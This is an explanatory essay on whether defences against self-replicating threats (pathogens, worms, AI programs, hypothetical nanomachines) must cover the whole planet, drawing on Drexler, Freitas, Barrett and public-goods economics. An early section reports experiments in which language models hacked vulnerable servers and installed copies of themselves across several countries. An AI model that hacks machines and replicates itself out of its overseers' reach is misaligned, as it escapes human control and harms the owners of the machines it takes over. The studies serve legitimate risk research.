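# Global and local defences against self-replicating threats: must an immune system cover the whole planet?

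## Self-replicating threats and the idea of a planetary immune system

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself that can also make copies. Viruses and computer worms are both replicators. Because each copy can make more, a replicator that starts in one place can endanger people far away. Since the 1980s, a small group of writers on future technology has discussed an automated defence, spread through the environment, that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as an animal's immune system destroys germs. They first proposed it as a defence against hypothetical self-replicating machines the size of bacteria, and others have since applied the idea to pandemics and software. Writers still disagree about whether such a defence would have to cover the whole planet.

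### Four kinds of replicator

Pathogens are viruses, bacteria and other organisms that cause disease. They are the oldest replicators in this debate and have by far the longest record of attack and defence.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) defines a computer worm as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input.

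Self-copying AI programs have so far been laboratory demonstrations. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent installing a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its application code and the software it needs to run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told language models to break into a vulnerable server and set up such a copy there. A fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. In another test, the same model started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The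 targets were easy, each with a single known type of flaw and no further layers of defence.

A prototype worm from Toronto and Cambridge was tested on a larger, isolated network of 33 machines. In seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 of them, working out a separate attack for each, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). Zhou and Freeman, of the AI developer Anthropic, judged in October 2026 that small models might be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. The small models in their experiments could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, though The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* noted that Anthropic had simplified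 the tests by removing some security steps.

Self-replicating nanomachines do not exist. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined them as factories the size of a cell, with tiny arms that would build copies of the whole factory from ordinary chemicals, a few atoms at a time. His main evidence that this was possible was that living cells already do something similar. Cells prove that molecular machinery can replicate, but it remains unknown whether anyone could build a version that is tougher and consumes more.

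### Doubling and the reproduction number

Self-replicators multiply so quickly because their copies make further copies. Drexler estimated that a replicator of a billion atoms, assembling a million atoms per second, would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium divides under good conditions. In ten hours, the original alone could make 36 copies, but if every copy also copied itself, the population would double 36 times, to more than 68 billion.

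The same doubling time shows why early action is so valuable. One kilogram of a replicator that doubles every 1,000 seconds, or roughly every 17 minutes, grows to about a tonne after ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024 kg), which take 2 hours and 47 minutes. After twenty doublings, at 5 hours and 33 minutes, there are more than 1,000 tonnes (2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kg). A defence that arrives then has about a thousand times as much to destroy as one that arrives after ten doublings. Making the defence a thousand times stronger therefore makes up for a delay of 2 hours and 47 minutes, which faster detection could have avoided.

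No replicator can keep doubling forever. Drexler calculated that his replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they kept doubling, but added that the bottle of chemicals feeding them would run out long before then. Doubling times also vary widely. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI program spreading over household devices to have a doubling time of days. At two days per doubling, the millionfold growth in the example above would take forty days instead of an afternoon.

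Doubling time measures how fast a replicator spreads. Whether it keeps spreading depends on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies or infections that each existing one causes. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose ten people have an infection. If R is 2, they infect 20 others, who infect 40, who infect 80. If R is 0.5, the ten infect five, who infect two or three more, and the outbreak ends after about ten further cases.

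R depends on the surroundings as much as on the replicator. Air and colleagues found that at the third step of a chain of copies, a model called Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6% of its attempts, excluding refusals. A copy with that success rate would reach an R of 1 only if it could try about 17 similarly vulnerable machines (17 × 0.06 ≈ 1), so the same program would die out on a network with five such machines in reach of each copy and spread on one with fifty. Defenders can also lower R by finding and destroying replicators, and they succeed if the average replicator makes fewer than one copy before it is destroyed.

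### Drexler's active shield

In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to live on almost anything could spread like blowing pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field called this the gray goo problem. In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler and two co-authors played down the risk of this happening by accident. They compared a replicator that could survive in the wild to a car that forages for fuel in the forest, which would be harder to design and more expensive than an ordinary car, and which nobody would build by mistake. They considered deliberate abuse the main danger. This makes defence harder, because it would face replicators that somebody had designed to get past it.

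Drexler arrived at his remedy by ruling out the alternatives. A dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system able to stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, so the threat would be possible before the defence was ready. In the meantime, whoever developed the technology first could confine experiments to sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, and release only machines that make a fixed set of products and cannot copy themselves without limit. This would delay other developers but not stop them. Stopping them indefinitely would take policing "on a totalitarian scale", which he considered roughly as dangerous as the threat itself. He called it brittle to hide behind a wall or run far away, because either would work only until a replicator breached the wall or crossed the distance.

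The remaining option was a defence that could respond, so Drexler proposed nanomachines that would act somewhat like white blood cells. He called any automated defence of this sort an "active shield", to distinguish it from a fixed wall. The shield was meant to detect and fight "dangerous replicators of all sorts", including any that intelligent opponents could design at the time.

In Chapter 12, Drexler illustrated how a shield would act with an example from a different field, a defence in space against nuclear missiles. It would sense (a thousand missiles have just taken off), assess (this looks like a first strike) and act (try to destroy them). The system would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side had launched them, and no general would command it from day to day. Its builders could not use it to attack or to blockade space, so their opponents would have less reason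 to fear it. Drexler wanted all active shields to protect without threatening.

He used the comparison with white blood cells as evidence as well as illustration. After a billion years of competition, cells still hold off viruses and bodies still hold off bacteria, which suggested to him that molecular machines can defend against molecular replicators, though he admitted that failures have also been common. He also thought defenders should generally do well because they fight on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. An immune system that recognises a germ can use the whole body's resources against it.

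Besides relying on the biological analogy, Drexler assumed that the first developer would gain an overwhelming lead and would probably use it to keep rivals from catching up. Shields would then face only what attackers could gather in secret within the protected territory. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineers, one year of it would give the shield a million years' worth of design work. Without such a lead, he wrote, the outcome of an arms race would be hard to predict. This assumption seems to deserve more attention than it usually gets, because it made his confidence in shields depend partly on who would attack them and with what resources.

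Neither chapter contains a design. Drexler acknowledged that nobody could yet describe the threats or the shields accurately. He proposed to learn by experiment. Engineers, hackers and hobbyists would pit replicators against shields inside sealed laboratories, and trials in Earthlike environments in space would follow. He did not work out how many defending machines a cubic metre of soil or air would need, or how they would tell a forbidden replicator from a permitted one. The shield was to protect "human life and Earth's biosphere", which implies very wide coverage, but he did not discuss whether a shield with gaps would still work.

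### How the question of reach arose

The question came up about a decade later on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. In August 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether anybody knew of work on the feasibility of active shields against an enemy armed with nanotechnology. Anders Sandberg, another regular, answered that immune systems do a fairly good job against natural "goo", though they use a noticeable amount of energy. He thought shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect.

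Bostrom (1997), replying under the subject line "Goo prophylaxis", found the word "shield" misleading because it suggests a spherical wall, and asked whether Sandberg had in mind something that would "permeate the whole domain". A wall looked like a poor investment to him because an attacker might blow a hole in it, perhaps with a nuclear explosive, for much less than it would cost to rebuild, and then send replicators into the unprotected interior. A defence that permeated the domain would avoid this weakness, but the balance of power between attacker and defender would remain in question. Bostrom drew some hope from biology, since higher organisms survive among viruses and bacteria. But those parasites evolved, and he wondered what would happen with designed ones, or with ones that used chemical reactions new to life. He added that perhaps this would be offset because the defence would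 also be designed.

Drexler had coined his term to get away from walls, so he already agreed with Bostrom on that point. Bostrom's phrase about the whole domain is more useful, because it raises the question of how far the shield must extend, which Drexler had left vague. Two years later, in a message to the same list about active shield concepts, Hal Finney (1999) took the permeating version for granted. He understood the shield as a dispersed set of nanobots that would exist throughout the ecosystem and destroy any harmful, "or perhaps just unapproved", nanobot they met. Within this worldwide layer, people could add local layers by keeping more of the nanobots in their houses and even in their bodies, hoping that the outer ones would deal with a threat before it got that close.

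*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) ranked possible causes of human extinction and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among sudden disasters. Like Drexler, Bostrom thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against it. He described that defence, in brackets, as "a global nanotech immune system", and gave "active shield" as another name for it. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had already calculated how quickly such machines might consume the biosphere. Some later writers have favoured "multipolar active shields" run by many parties.

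*We can build an immune system for the planet* (Bray, 2020), written for the Atlantic Council think tank in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, applies the image to threats that already exist. It recalls a proposal that DARPA, the American defence research agency, received in 2013 and 2016 but did not fund. The system would have detected new pathogens in air, water or soil, sequenced their genes, and searched by computer for a therapy that might neutralise them. One stated advantage was that the world would no longer have to wait for governments to report outbreaks inside their own borders. Bray's version resembles white blood cells much less than Drexler's does. Its main purpose was to shorten the time between the appearance of a pathogen and a treatment. The plan also included spreading the treatment by rain or through the drinking water, which needs far more justification than the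 article gives.

David Bray suggested a similar idea for software, also in 2016. Because internet-connected devices were multiplying faster than anyone could secure them, he proposed a "public health model" that would monitor devices for abnormal behaviour to contain an attack quickly, without revealing who owned them or what the owners were doing.

These proposals have led to a dispute over whether a defence against replicators must cover the whole planet. One side argues that it must, because replicators will grow in any undefended place until they can overwhelm all the defended ones. The other side argues that many local, overlapping defences can be enough, and that they are safer than a single worldwide system, which could fail or be taken over by people who would misuse it.

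## What "covering the whole planet" can mean

Finney's nanobots and Bray's pathogen sensors would both have been worldwide defences, but only the nanobots would have destroyed a threat on the spot. People probably disagree about whether a defence must be global partly because they have different kinds of coverage in mind, or want different results from it.

### Five meanings of "global"

A defence can be global because it detects threats everywhere, protects everywhere, can respond everywhere, uses the same design everywhere, or is run by a single authority. Each can exist without the others.

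Coverage against replicators can mean sensing or protection. Sensing coverage is the share of places where somebody would notice a replicator. Protective coverage is the share of places, people or machines that a replicator cannot use because something defends them. Sensing coverage could be 100% while protective coverage was zero. Satellites, for example, can spot large forest fires almost anywhere on Earth, including in regions where nobody will come to put them out. Protection can also exist without sensing, since a measles vaccine protects the people who have received it even if nobody nearby is looking for measles.

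Sensors protect only the people who receive their warnings. SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, spread from China in 2003. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Infectious Disease* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett described the main problem as a failure to report the outbreak more than a failure to detect it. China had no legal duty to tell the World Health Organization (WHO), because the international rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Countries also have a reason not to report outbreaks, since doing so can reduce their trade.

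A defence can respond anywhere without a permanent presence everywhere. When Barrett wrote, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention often investigated unusual outbreaks in countries that lacked the experts to do so. Sending a team works best when an outbreak is sudden and easy to see, as with Ebola. HIV emerged gradually over a wide area, so a team ready to fly anywhere would not have been alerted.

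Countries can use a defence with the same design without sharing a government. One company's antivirus software can protect machines in a hundred countries because their owners choose to install it. The polio campaign used the same oral vaccine in many countries, but it could not compel any of them to take part. In 2003 the Nigerian state of Kano declined to join a national vaccination drive after Muslim leaders falsely claimed that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs.

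Worldwide authority does not guarantee worldwide coverage. Revised WHO rules that took effect in 2007 obliged countries to maintain surveillance and to report events that might become international emergencies, but a country without laboratories could accept those rules and still miss an outbreak. Worldwide coverage, in turn, may not require a single authority. Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that control over dangerous technologies must reach the whole Earth, because uneven control would create "havens" for dangerous activity, but the systems he considers range from a single superintelligent AI to a distributed network of AIs. He expects decentralised monitoring to be weak at enforcing rules on anyone who insists on secrecy, so a central authority might still make worldwide coverage easier to achieve.

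### What counts as success

People also differ on what a defence must achieve. The strictest standard is that no outbreak happens anywhere. A weaker one is that those who have a defence stay safe, whatever happens to everyone else. The weakest is that humanity survives.

To place these standards, it helps to use the three layers of defence that Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). (Sandberg is the same person who discussed active shields with Bostrom in 1997.) Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening at all, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. A threat must get past all three layers to cause extinction, so its probability of doing so is

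p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

Suppose a replicator has a 20% chance of causing an outbreak this century, an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and such a catastrophe has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The defence then has a 20% chance of failing if any outbreak counts as a failure, but a 0.1% chance (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001) if only extinction counts.

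Halving any of the three numbers halves the risk of extinction. Cutting e from 5% to 2.5%, perhaps by stocking remote shelters, would reduce that risk as much as cutting c from 20% to 10%, but it would not help the people outside the shelters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually be divided among all three layers, because the cheapest improvements in each layer run out.

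This formula has no separate factor for the safety of those who are defended. An island might stay safe while the response fails everywhere else, and a well-defended city might suffer badly in an outbreak that never becomes global. Assessing their safety requires the chance that the threat gets past their particular defence, which g does not give.

Whether a defence must cover the whole planet depends on what it has to achieve. To prevent every outbreak, it has to work everywhere one could start, which may be much less than the whole planet. If only ten laboratories could build a particular replicator, guarding those ten would be enough until another laboratory could build it too. Natural pathogens can emerge in far more places. To protect its own people, a country may need to cover only its own territory, if it can keep out threats that grow elsewhere.

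A few protected places might be enough for humanity to survive, depending on how the threat reaches people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of risk on this basis. A pandemic is a vector risk. It travels with its hosts, so to kill everyone it would have to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and the occupants of disaster shelters. A deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere is a ubiquity risk, which needs no carrier. Deliberate attackers pose an agency risk, because they could look for survivors and plan around their shelters. Drexler's pollen-like replicators seem closest to a ubiquity risk. Against them, even human survival, the least demanding standard, might require a defence that covers the planet, unless a sealed refuge could keep going without the biosphere around it.

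### How the efforts of several countries combine

A worldwide defence is often what economists call a public good, meaning that no country can keep the others from benefiting and one country's benefit leaves no less for the rest. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities: a weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets, and a best-shot good, where the largest does. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with the defence of a city. The city's safety may depend on the total work its people put into a wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

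Suppose country A puts 10 units of effort into a shared defence, B puts in 6 and C puts in 2. The table shows how much protection they get, and how much they would get if one of them added 2 units.

| Rule | Protection at first | If A adds 2 | If B adds 2 | If C adds 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum of efforts | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best shot | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
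| Weighted sum | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

The last row is an intermediate case, of a kind Hirshleifer (1985) described in a correction to the earlier paper. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives the smaller ones more weight, here 1, ½ and ¼. Everyone's effort counts, but extra effort from C helps most. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) uses the term "weaker-link" for goods between the sum and the weakest link. Many real defences are probably of this kind, in that a gap weakens them without making the rest worthless.

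The rule also affects how willing countries are to contribute. If C cuts its effort from 2 to 1 under the weakest-link rule, it halves its own protection along with everyone else's, so it cannot leave the work to others. Under the best-shot rule, B and C can contribute nothing and still get 10. Hirshleifer therefore expected less underprovision with weakest-link goods than with ordinary public goods, and more with best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, strongly confirmed this pattern.

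This argument works best when members have similar costs and benefits, so it offers limited reassurance for a defence that must have no gaps. Varian showed that the member with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable a weakest-link system is. When costs differ, adding members tends to make the system less reliable, because a larger group is likely to include a member in a worse position. Chance failures also become more likely as the group grows. If each of 200 countries had an independent 99% chance of doing its part, the chance that all of them did so would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

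### What Barrett found for disease control

Barrett has applied these classes to infectious disease, where the need for global coverage depends on the goal. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett 2004) separates goals that countries can reach locally from eradication, which they can reach only together. Elimination ends transmission in one region, while eradication ends it permanently worldwide. Eradication is a weakest-link good because, as Barrett explains in *Global Disease Eradication*, it succeeds only if the lowest level of immunisation in any country reaches the critical coverage, the protective coverage at which R falls to 1. One holdout can reinfect other countries, as when nine countries that had been free of polio imported it from Nigeria in 2003, the year of Kano's refusal.

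Barrett is less optimistic than Hirshleifer about the incentives of the last holdout. As other countries vaccinate more, fewer infections reach the remaining one, so it has less to gain from vaccinating. It also receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of elimination. Suppose that elimination would cost the last country 10 and save it 6, while saving everyone else 100. The world as a whole would gain, but the country would lose 4. Agreeing on a common goal does not solve this problem, so somebody has to pay or pressure the last country. Richer countries, for example, paid part of the cost of eradicating smallpox.

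Short of eradication, whether one country's efforts help the others depends on the disease. According to *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic paper on COVID-19, an outbreak anywhere puts all other countries at risk. That fits a new disease to which nobody is immune, and Barrett likewise treats control of SARS at its source as a benefit to the whole world. It fits measles less well, because a country that keeps its vaccination rate high enough will not suffer an epidemic from a few imported cases. Such a country gains little when another controls measles slightly better.

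Drug resistance is harder to keep out. A country that prevents resistant germs from developing at home can still import them, and its existing drugs will not work against them. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett gives the example of artemisinin, a malaria drug. Combining it with other drugs greatly lowers the chance that resistance develops, but if just one country uses artemisinin alone, resistant strains may arise there and spread around the world. By contrast, he classes the investigation of a new outbreak as a best-shot good, because one sufficiently expert team can do it for everybody. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* mentions that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their cooperation on climate change to make a significant difference, whereas a country of any size can prevent the eradication of polio.

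### Unanimous, majority and local strategies

Defences also differ in how many people have to cooperate. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished three kinds of strategy. A single person or small group can make a unanimous strategy fail catastrophically. A majority strategy works if most members of a large group, such as voters or countries, go along with it. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a task. Yudkowsky called unanimous strategies unworkable and thought majority strategies sometimes succeed after decades of effort. He usually found local strategies the most plausible, since raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing politics worldwide.

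Yudkowsky's main subject was powerful AI, and he asked what a single dangerous system could do. A majority strategy would be enough if the first powerful AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself and a majority of safe AIs could protect people from a few dangerous ones. Protection would be easier still if one safe AI, together with human institutions, could hold off any number of dangerous ones. He thought it more likely that the first AI to pass some threshold would decide the outcome. Somebody would then have to build a safe one on the first try, before anyone else built a dangerous one. This is a local strategy because it needs to succeed in only one place, though he considered it extremely difficult.

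He thought the situation would be hopeless if a single AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of safe AIs, and no AI could stop researchers from building more AIs. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs will eventually turn up. A defence against such a threat would need everyone to cooperate indefinitely.

Yudkowsky added that people cannot choose which case they are in. He wrote that whether one defector can cause a global catastrophe with AI is a natural feature of the technology, which they can no more decide than the speed of light. This seems too strong for replicators in general. A virus that would devastate an unvaccinated world might fail to spread in a vaccinated one, so people can move some threats out of the unanimous class by preparing for them.

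Drexler's plan for an active shield is only partly a local strategy. A single well-funded project might develop the shield, but Yudkowsky worried, as Drexler did, that the threat would come first, because attack tends to need less sophistication than defence. Guns, for example, appeared centuries before bulletproof vests. Everyone able to build the dangerous replicator would then have to refrain until the shield was ready. Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology tends to require unanimity. Drexler assumed that the first developer would have an overwhelming lead, which avoids this problem because only that developer would have to refrain.

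### What moves a threat from one class to another

The parts of a planetary immune system fall into different classes. Designing a treatment or a software patch is a best-shot task, since one good design can serve everyone if its owner shares it. Producing enough doses is closer to a sum of efforts. Wiping out the threat everywhere, or preventing anyone from ever releasing it, is a weakest-link task. Detection falls somewhere in between, because sensors in one country can warn all the others, but only after the threat has reached that country.

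For protection, the most important feature of a threat is probably whether a defended place can keep it out. Hirshleifer illustrated weakest-link goods with a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an inhabitant could build a dyke around all of their own land. On a square island divided between two owners, each owner's coast is two side lengths long. An owner who also builds along the boundary needs three side lengths of dyke, or 50% more, and no longer depends on the neighbour.

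A shared dyke is still cheaper, because enclosing the whole island takes four side lengths, compared with five if one owner builds the inner dyke and the other completes the ring around their own half. The case for a common defence then rests on saving money rather than on the claim that everyone drowns without it. This is a good objection to the island example, but it only partly applies to replicators. A replicator could use the neighbour's land to make more copies of itself, and might eventually make enough to overwhelm the inner dyke, whereas the sea gets no higher by flooding that land.

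How many places need their own defence also depends on how fast the threat multiplies. If it takes days to double, a few capable countries might have time to help wherever it appears. Drexler's replicators could multiply a millionfold before a team arrived from another continent, so every place would need a defence already in place. Help can also come too late against a slow threat if it stays hidden, which is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count a long incubation period among the features that weaken the response.

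If an accident is equally likely in each of the three countries in the table, it will meet a defence of 6 units on average, but a deliberate attacker can choose country C, where the defence is 2. If deliberate abuse is the main danger, as Drexler and his co-authors thought, raising the lowest defence matters more than raising the average.

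## The argument that one undefended place is enough

An attacker who picks the least defended country does the most damage if the replicator can spread from there to everyone else. People who think a defence must be worldwide usually assume that it can. Their argument has four premises:

1. However good the defence is, some place stays undefended.
2. A replicator can grow there without anyone noticing.
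3. It can grow large enough to overwhelm the defended places, or to ruin something they share with it, such as air or soil.
4. No response that starts later can catch up.

If all four premises are true, a defence with one gap fails. If any is false, a gap may still do harm, but it does not mean that defences everywhere else will fail.

Yudkowsky argued for this view in August 1997, in a reply to Sandberg under the subject line "Goo prophylaxis". He wrote that the defending nanomachines would have to be "EVERYWHERE", including the air, the water and Earth's molten core, because otherwise the goo could gain a foothold. Defenders that lost one machine for each one they destroyed could still wipe out a few scattered spores, but a much larger mass of goo would overwhelm them. If a city has a million tonnes of defenders against a hundred million tonnes of goo, and each side loses a tonne for every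 tonne it destroys, the city loses all its defenders and ninety-nine million tonnes of goo remain. The city also has the added burden of keeping its people alive.

Sandberg agreed that an immune system is weaker when nobody else has one, and thought the ultimate defence would protect mountains, squirrels and grass as well as people. But he believed defence was easier than attack, because "antibodies" that bind hostile machines into inert lumps should be simpler to build than machines that eat everything. He thought a factory could also make antibodies faster than the goo could multiply, since the goo would also have to break in and defend itself. Yudkowsky answered that the goo could use antibodies too. Neither had figures for how fast the goo would grow or how soon anybody would see it.

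### Which undefended places matter

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to supply such figures. "Ecophagy" is his word for self-copying nanomachines eating the environment. Nobody has built such a machine, so he had to estimate his inputs from chemistry and from Drexler's designs, and one of the most important could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. His account of how the quantities depend on each other is more reliable than his estimates of their values.

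Some place would almost certainly stay undefended, but many places, including the molten core, need no defence because they would be useless to a replicator. A replicator needs energy as well as material, and rock deep underground supplies very little energy. Natural radioactivity there yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the nanomachine designs of the time needed at least 100,000. About 120 kilometres down, the temperature would also exceed what Freitas thought any reasonable design could withstand.

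The remaining places are still very large. Living things are the best source of carbon and energy, but replicators might also grow on bare rock in sunlight, in the air, or on the methane stored under the seabed. Growth on rock would be slow because the amount of sunlight limits it. Even if the replicators covered all the land from the start, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things.

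The seabed most resembles the undefended gap that Yudkowsky feared. Its methane and the carbon dioxide dissolved in seawater together contain more than ten times as much carbon as all living things. In Freitas's "gray plankton" scenario, replicators multiply there, far from people, and then come ashore in large numbers.

Small, scattered gaps may also be harmless because, once protective coverage reaches the critical level, a replicator finds the next gap too rarely to keep R above 1.

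### Whether anyone would notice the growth

Replicators give off heat as they build copies. Freitas assumed about 100 megajoules for each kilogram built, and estimated that the fastest plausible design would copy itself every 100 seconds. At that rate, one kilogram of replicators gives off a megawatt, and a tonne gives off a gigawatt, about the electrical output of a large power station. A kilogram that takes two days to copy itself gives off less than 600 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. It is therefore hard for a replicator to grow fast without giving off a lot of heat.

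Freitas estimated that replicators with a copying time of 100 seconds could consume the biosphere in about two hours if heat did not matter. If they kept the warming they caused to about 4°C, which he considered close to the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements, they would need about 20 months. Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to detect.

The 20 months are not very reassuring, because defenders who waited for the climate to warm would start with a large mass of replicators to fight. By Freitas's formula, replicators with a copying time of 100 seconds would warm the Earth by 4°C once they weighed about 10 million tonnes. That is 0.0002% of the mass of all living things, so almost the whole biosphere would still be there to save, but defenders would have to fight all 10 million tonnes. Freitas recommended that satellites watch the whole surface in infrared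 for hot spots, which could show a much smaller growth, rather than waiting for the climate to change.

His estimate also depends heavily on how much energy the replicators waste. Drexler had suggested that very efficient machines might dissipate only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of what Freitas assumed. The last doubling could then take about 17 minutes without boiling the water in the environment, compared with about 12 days for the machines Freitas assumed. Freitas knew of no design this efficient, and he expected machines that could digest every kind of living matter to be especially wasteful. This seems reasonable for early designs, but it is weaker evidence about what a determined designer might manage after decades of work.

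Slow replicators could avoid being detected by their heat, but they would need many years to consume the biosphere, and plants would grow back as they did so. Freitas calculated that replicators might have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year to outpace this regrowth. Finding these slow replicators would require sampling soil, water and air. He expected thermometers on the seabed to reveal replicators with a copying time of 1,000 seconds once their total mass reached about 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of the carbon available to them in the oceans.

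He also worked out what it would take to inspect every non-bacterial cell on Earth once a year. There are about 3 × 10²⁶ such cells, so inspectors would have to visit about 10¹⁹ of them every second. If each visit took 100 seconds, the job would need 10²¹ monitoring devices. Devices the size of a bacterium would have a total volume of only 1,000 cubic metres, equal to a cube with sides of ten metres. They would use about 10 gigawatts, or 0.1% of the power people used at the time.

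Inspectors who visit each cell only once a year should still catch something that doubles every 1,000 seconds, because the more copies there are, the sooner an inspector meets one. If each replicator occupies its own cell, inspectors should find the first four hours after growth begins, when there are about 22,000 of them, weighing less than a microgram in total.

This scheme leaves out bacteria, which Freitas took to be about half of all living matter, as well as air, water and rock. He proposed other kinds of monitoring for those. A monitor must also recognise a replicator designed to look harmless, and Freitas left the problem of telling harmful things from harmless ones to later research.

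These results favour worldwide sensing, because the signs of growth appear where it happens and have to be detected there. They do not show that every place needs its own defenders. A region with sensors and no defenders would be a gap in protective coverage, but a replicator could not grow there undetected for long.

### How quickly growth in one place reaches the others

A warning is useful only if help can arrive before the replicator has spread. Freitas assumed that airborne replicators would drift with the wind at about 10 metres per second. They would take about 30 days to cover the Earth from a single release site, but six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites, because each population would only have to spread until it met its neighbours. The time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sites, so 10,000 sites make the spread about 100 times faster.

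After an accident in one undefended place, a response team on another continent has days or weeks to get there. A deliberate attacker could use the same place to build up a supply of replicators, fly it around the world and release it everywhere at once. Defenders who start from a few central bases might then arrive too late almost everywhere.

Airborne replicators are also the clearest example of a threat that could ruin a resource everybody shares. Freitas imagined a "gray dust" that takes its carbon from the air and its power from sunlight. A city that kept out all the dust would still lose its sunlight and its crops. The smallest version that could survive ultraviolet light would copy itself in about 2,750 seconds. Starting from one machine, the dust could block all sunlight in two days if wind did not limit its spread. In practice, that would probably take a couple of hundred release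 sites. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect the dust when it blocked about 1%, about 3.5 hours before it blocked everything.

Better sensors would add little warning time. Freitas thought that improved dust monitors might detect the dust at a hundred-millionth of its full amount. That is a millionth of the mass otherwise needed for detection, but it would lengthen the warning only from 3.5 hours to about 14.

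His remedy was to keep defenders ready in advance. Nanomachines carrying pieces of an extremely fine net would rise above the dust and sink through it, filtering the air. The fleet would weigh about 88,000 tonnes, divided among a million launch sites, about one for every town, with 88 kilograms at each. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours, longer than the warning, so the sky might still go dark. But the dust would then stop growing exponentially, because its machines would shade one another. It would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, and the nets could catch up in that time.

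The calculations for dust and for many release sites therefore support placing stockpiles in advance, because nobody could build or ship enough defenders in a few hours. A million depots 23 kilometres apart come close to protecting the whole planet, even though the defenders in them stay inactive until someone raises the alarm.

Freitas also considered an attack on a single human body, which shows why replicators that multiply elsewhere are dangerous even to people who have defences. About 42 grams of hostile machines, spread through the body and drilling through tissue, could kill in one second, while one milligram would take about 60 years. A body that can detect a milligram therefore has plenty of time to deal with a small intrusion, but almost none if the machines multiply elsewhere and arrive in bulk.

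### Whether a response can catch up

Freitas expected a malicious attack to have two phases. The replicators would first multiply as quietly as possible, then stop copying themselves and begin the destruction. He thought defenders would have three advantages during the first phase. They can manufacture and position their machines beforehand, their machines do not have to copy themselves while they fight, and destroying a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction starts, only the first of these advantages remains fully effective.

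He then gave a condition for holding the attackers' numbers constant:

defender mass ≥ (time to destroy ÷ replication time) × attacker mass

Unchecked attackers would double their mass in one replication time, so the defenders must destroy at least the attackers' starting mass in that time. If a defender needs 100 seconds to find and destroy an attacker of its own size, and the attacker needs 1,000 seconds to copy itself, each defender can destroy ten attackers in one replication time. The required ratio of defender mass to attacker mass is therefore 0.1, so a stockpile of 10⁶ kg of defenders can stop 10⁷ kg of attackers from increasing.

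One kilogram of attackers grows to 10⁷ kg in about 23 doublings. A stockpile 100 times larger can hold off 100 times as many attackers, but the attackers reach that larger mass in fewer than seven further doublings. The table gives the results for replicators of different speeds, assuming a defender always needs 100 seconds per attacker.

| Replication time | Attackers that 10⁶ kg of defenders can hold | Time for 1 kg to grow that large | Extra time with 100 times the stockpile |
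|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 seconds | 10⁶ kg | 33 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 1,000 seconds | 10⁷ kg | 6.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 2 days | 1.7 × 10⁹ kg | 61 days | 13 days |

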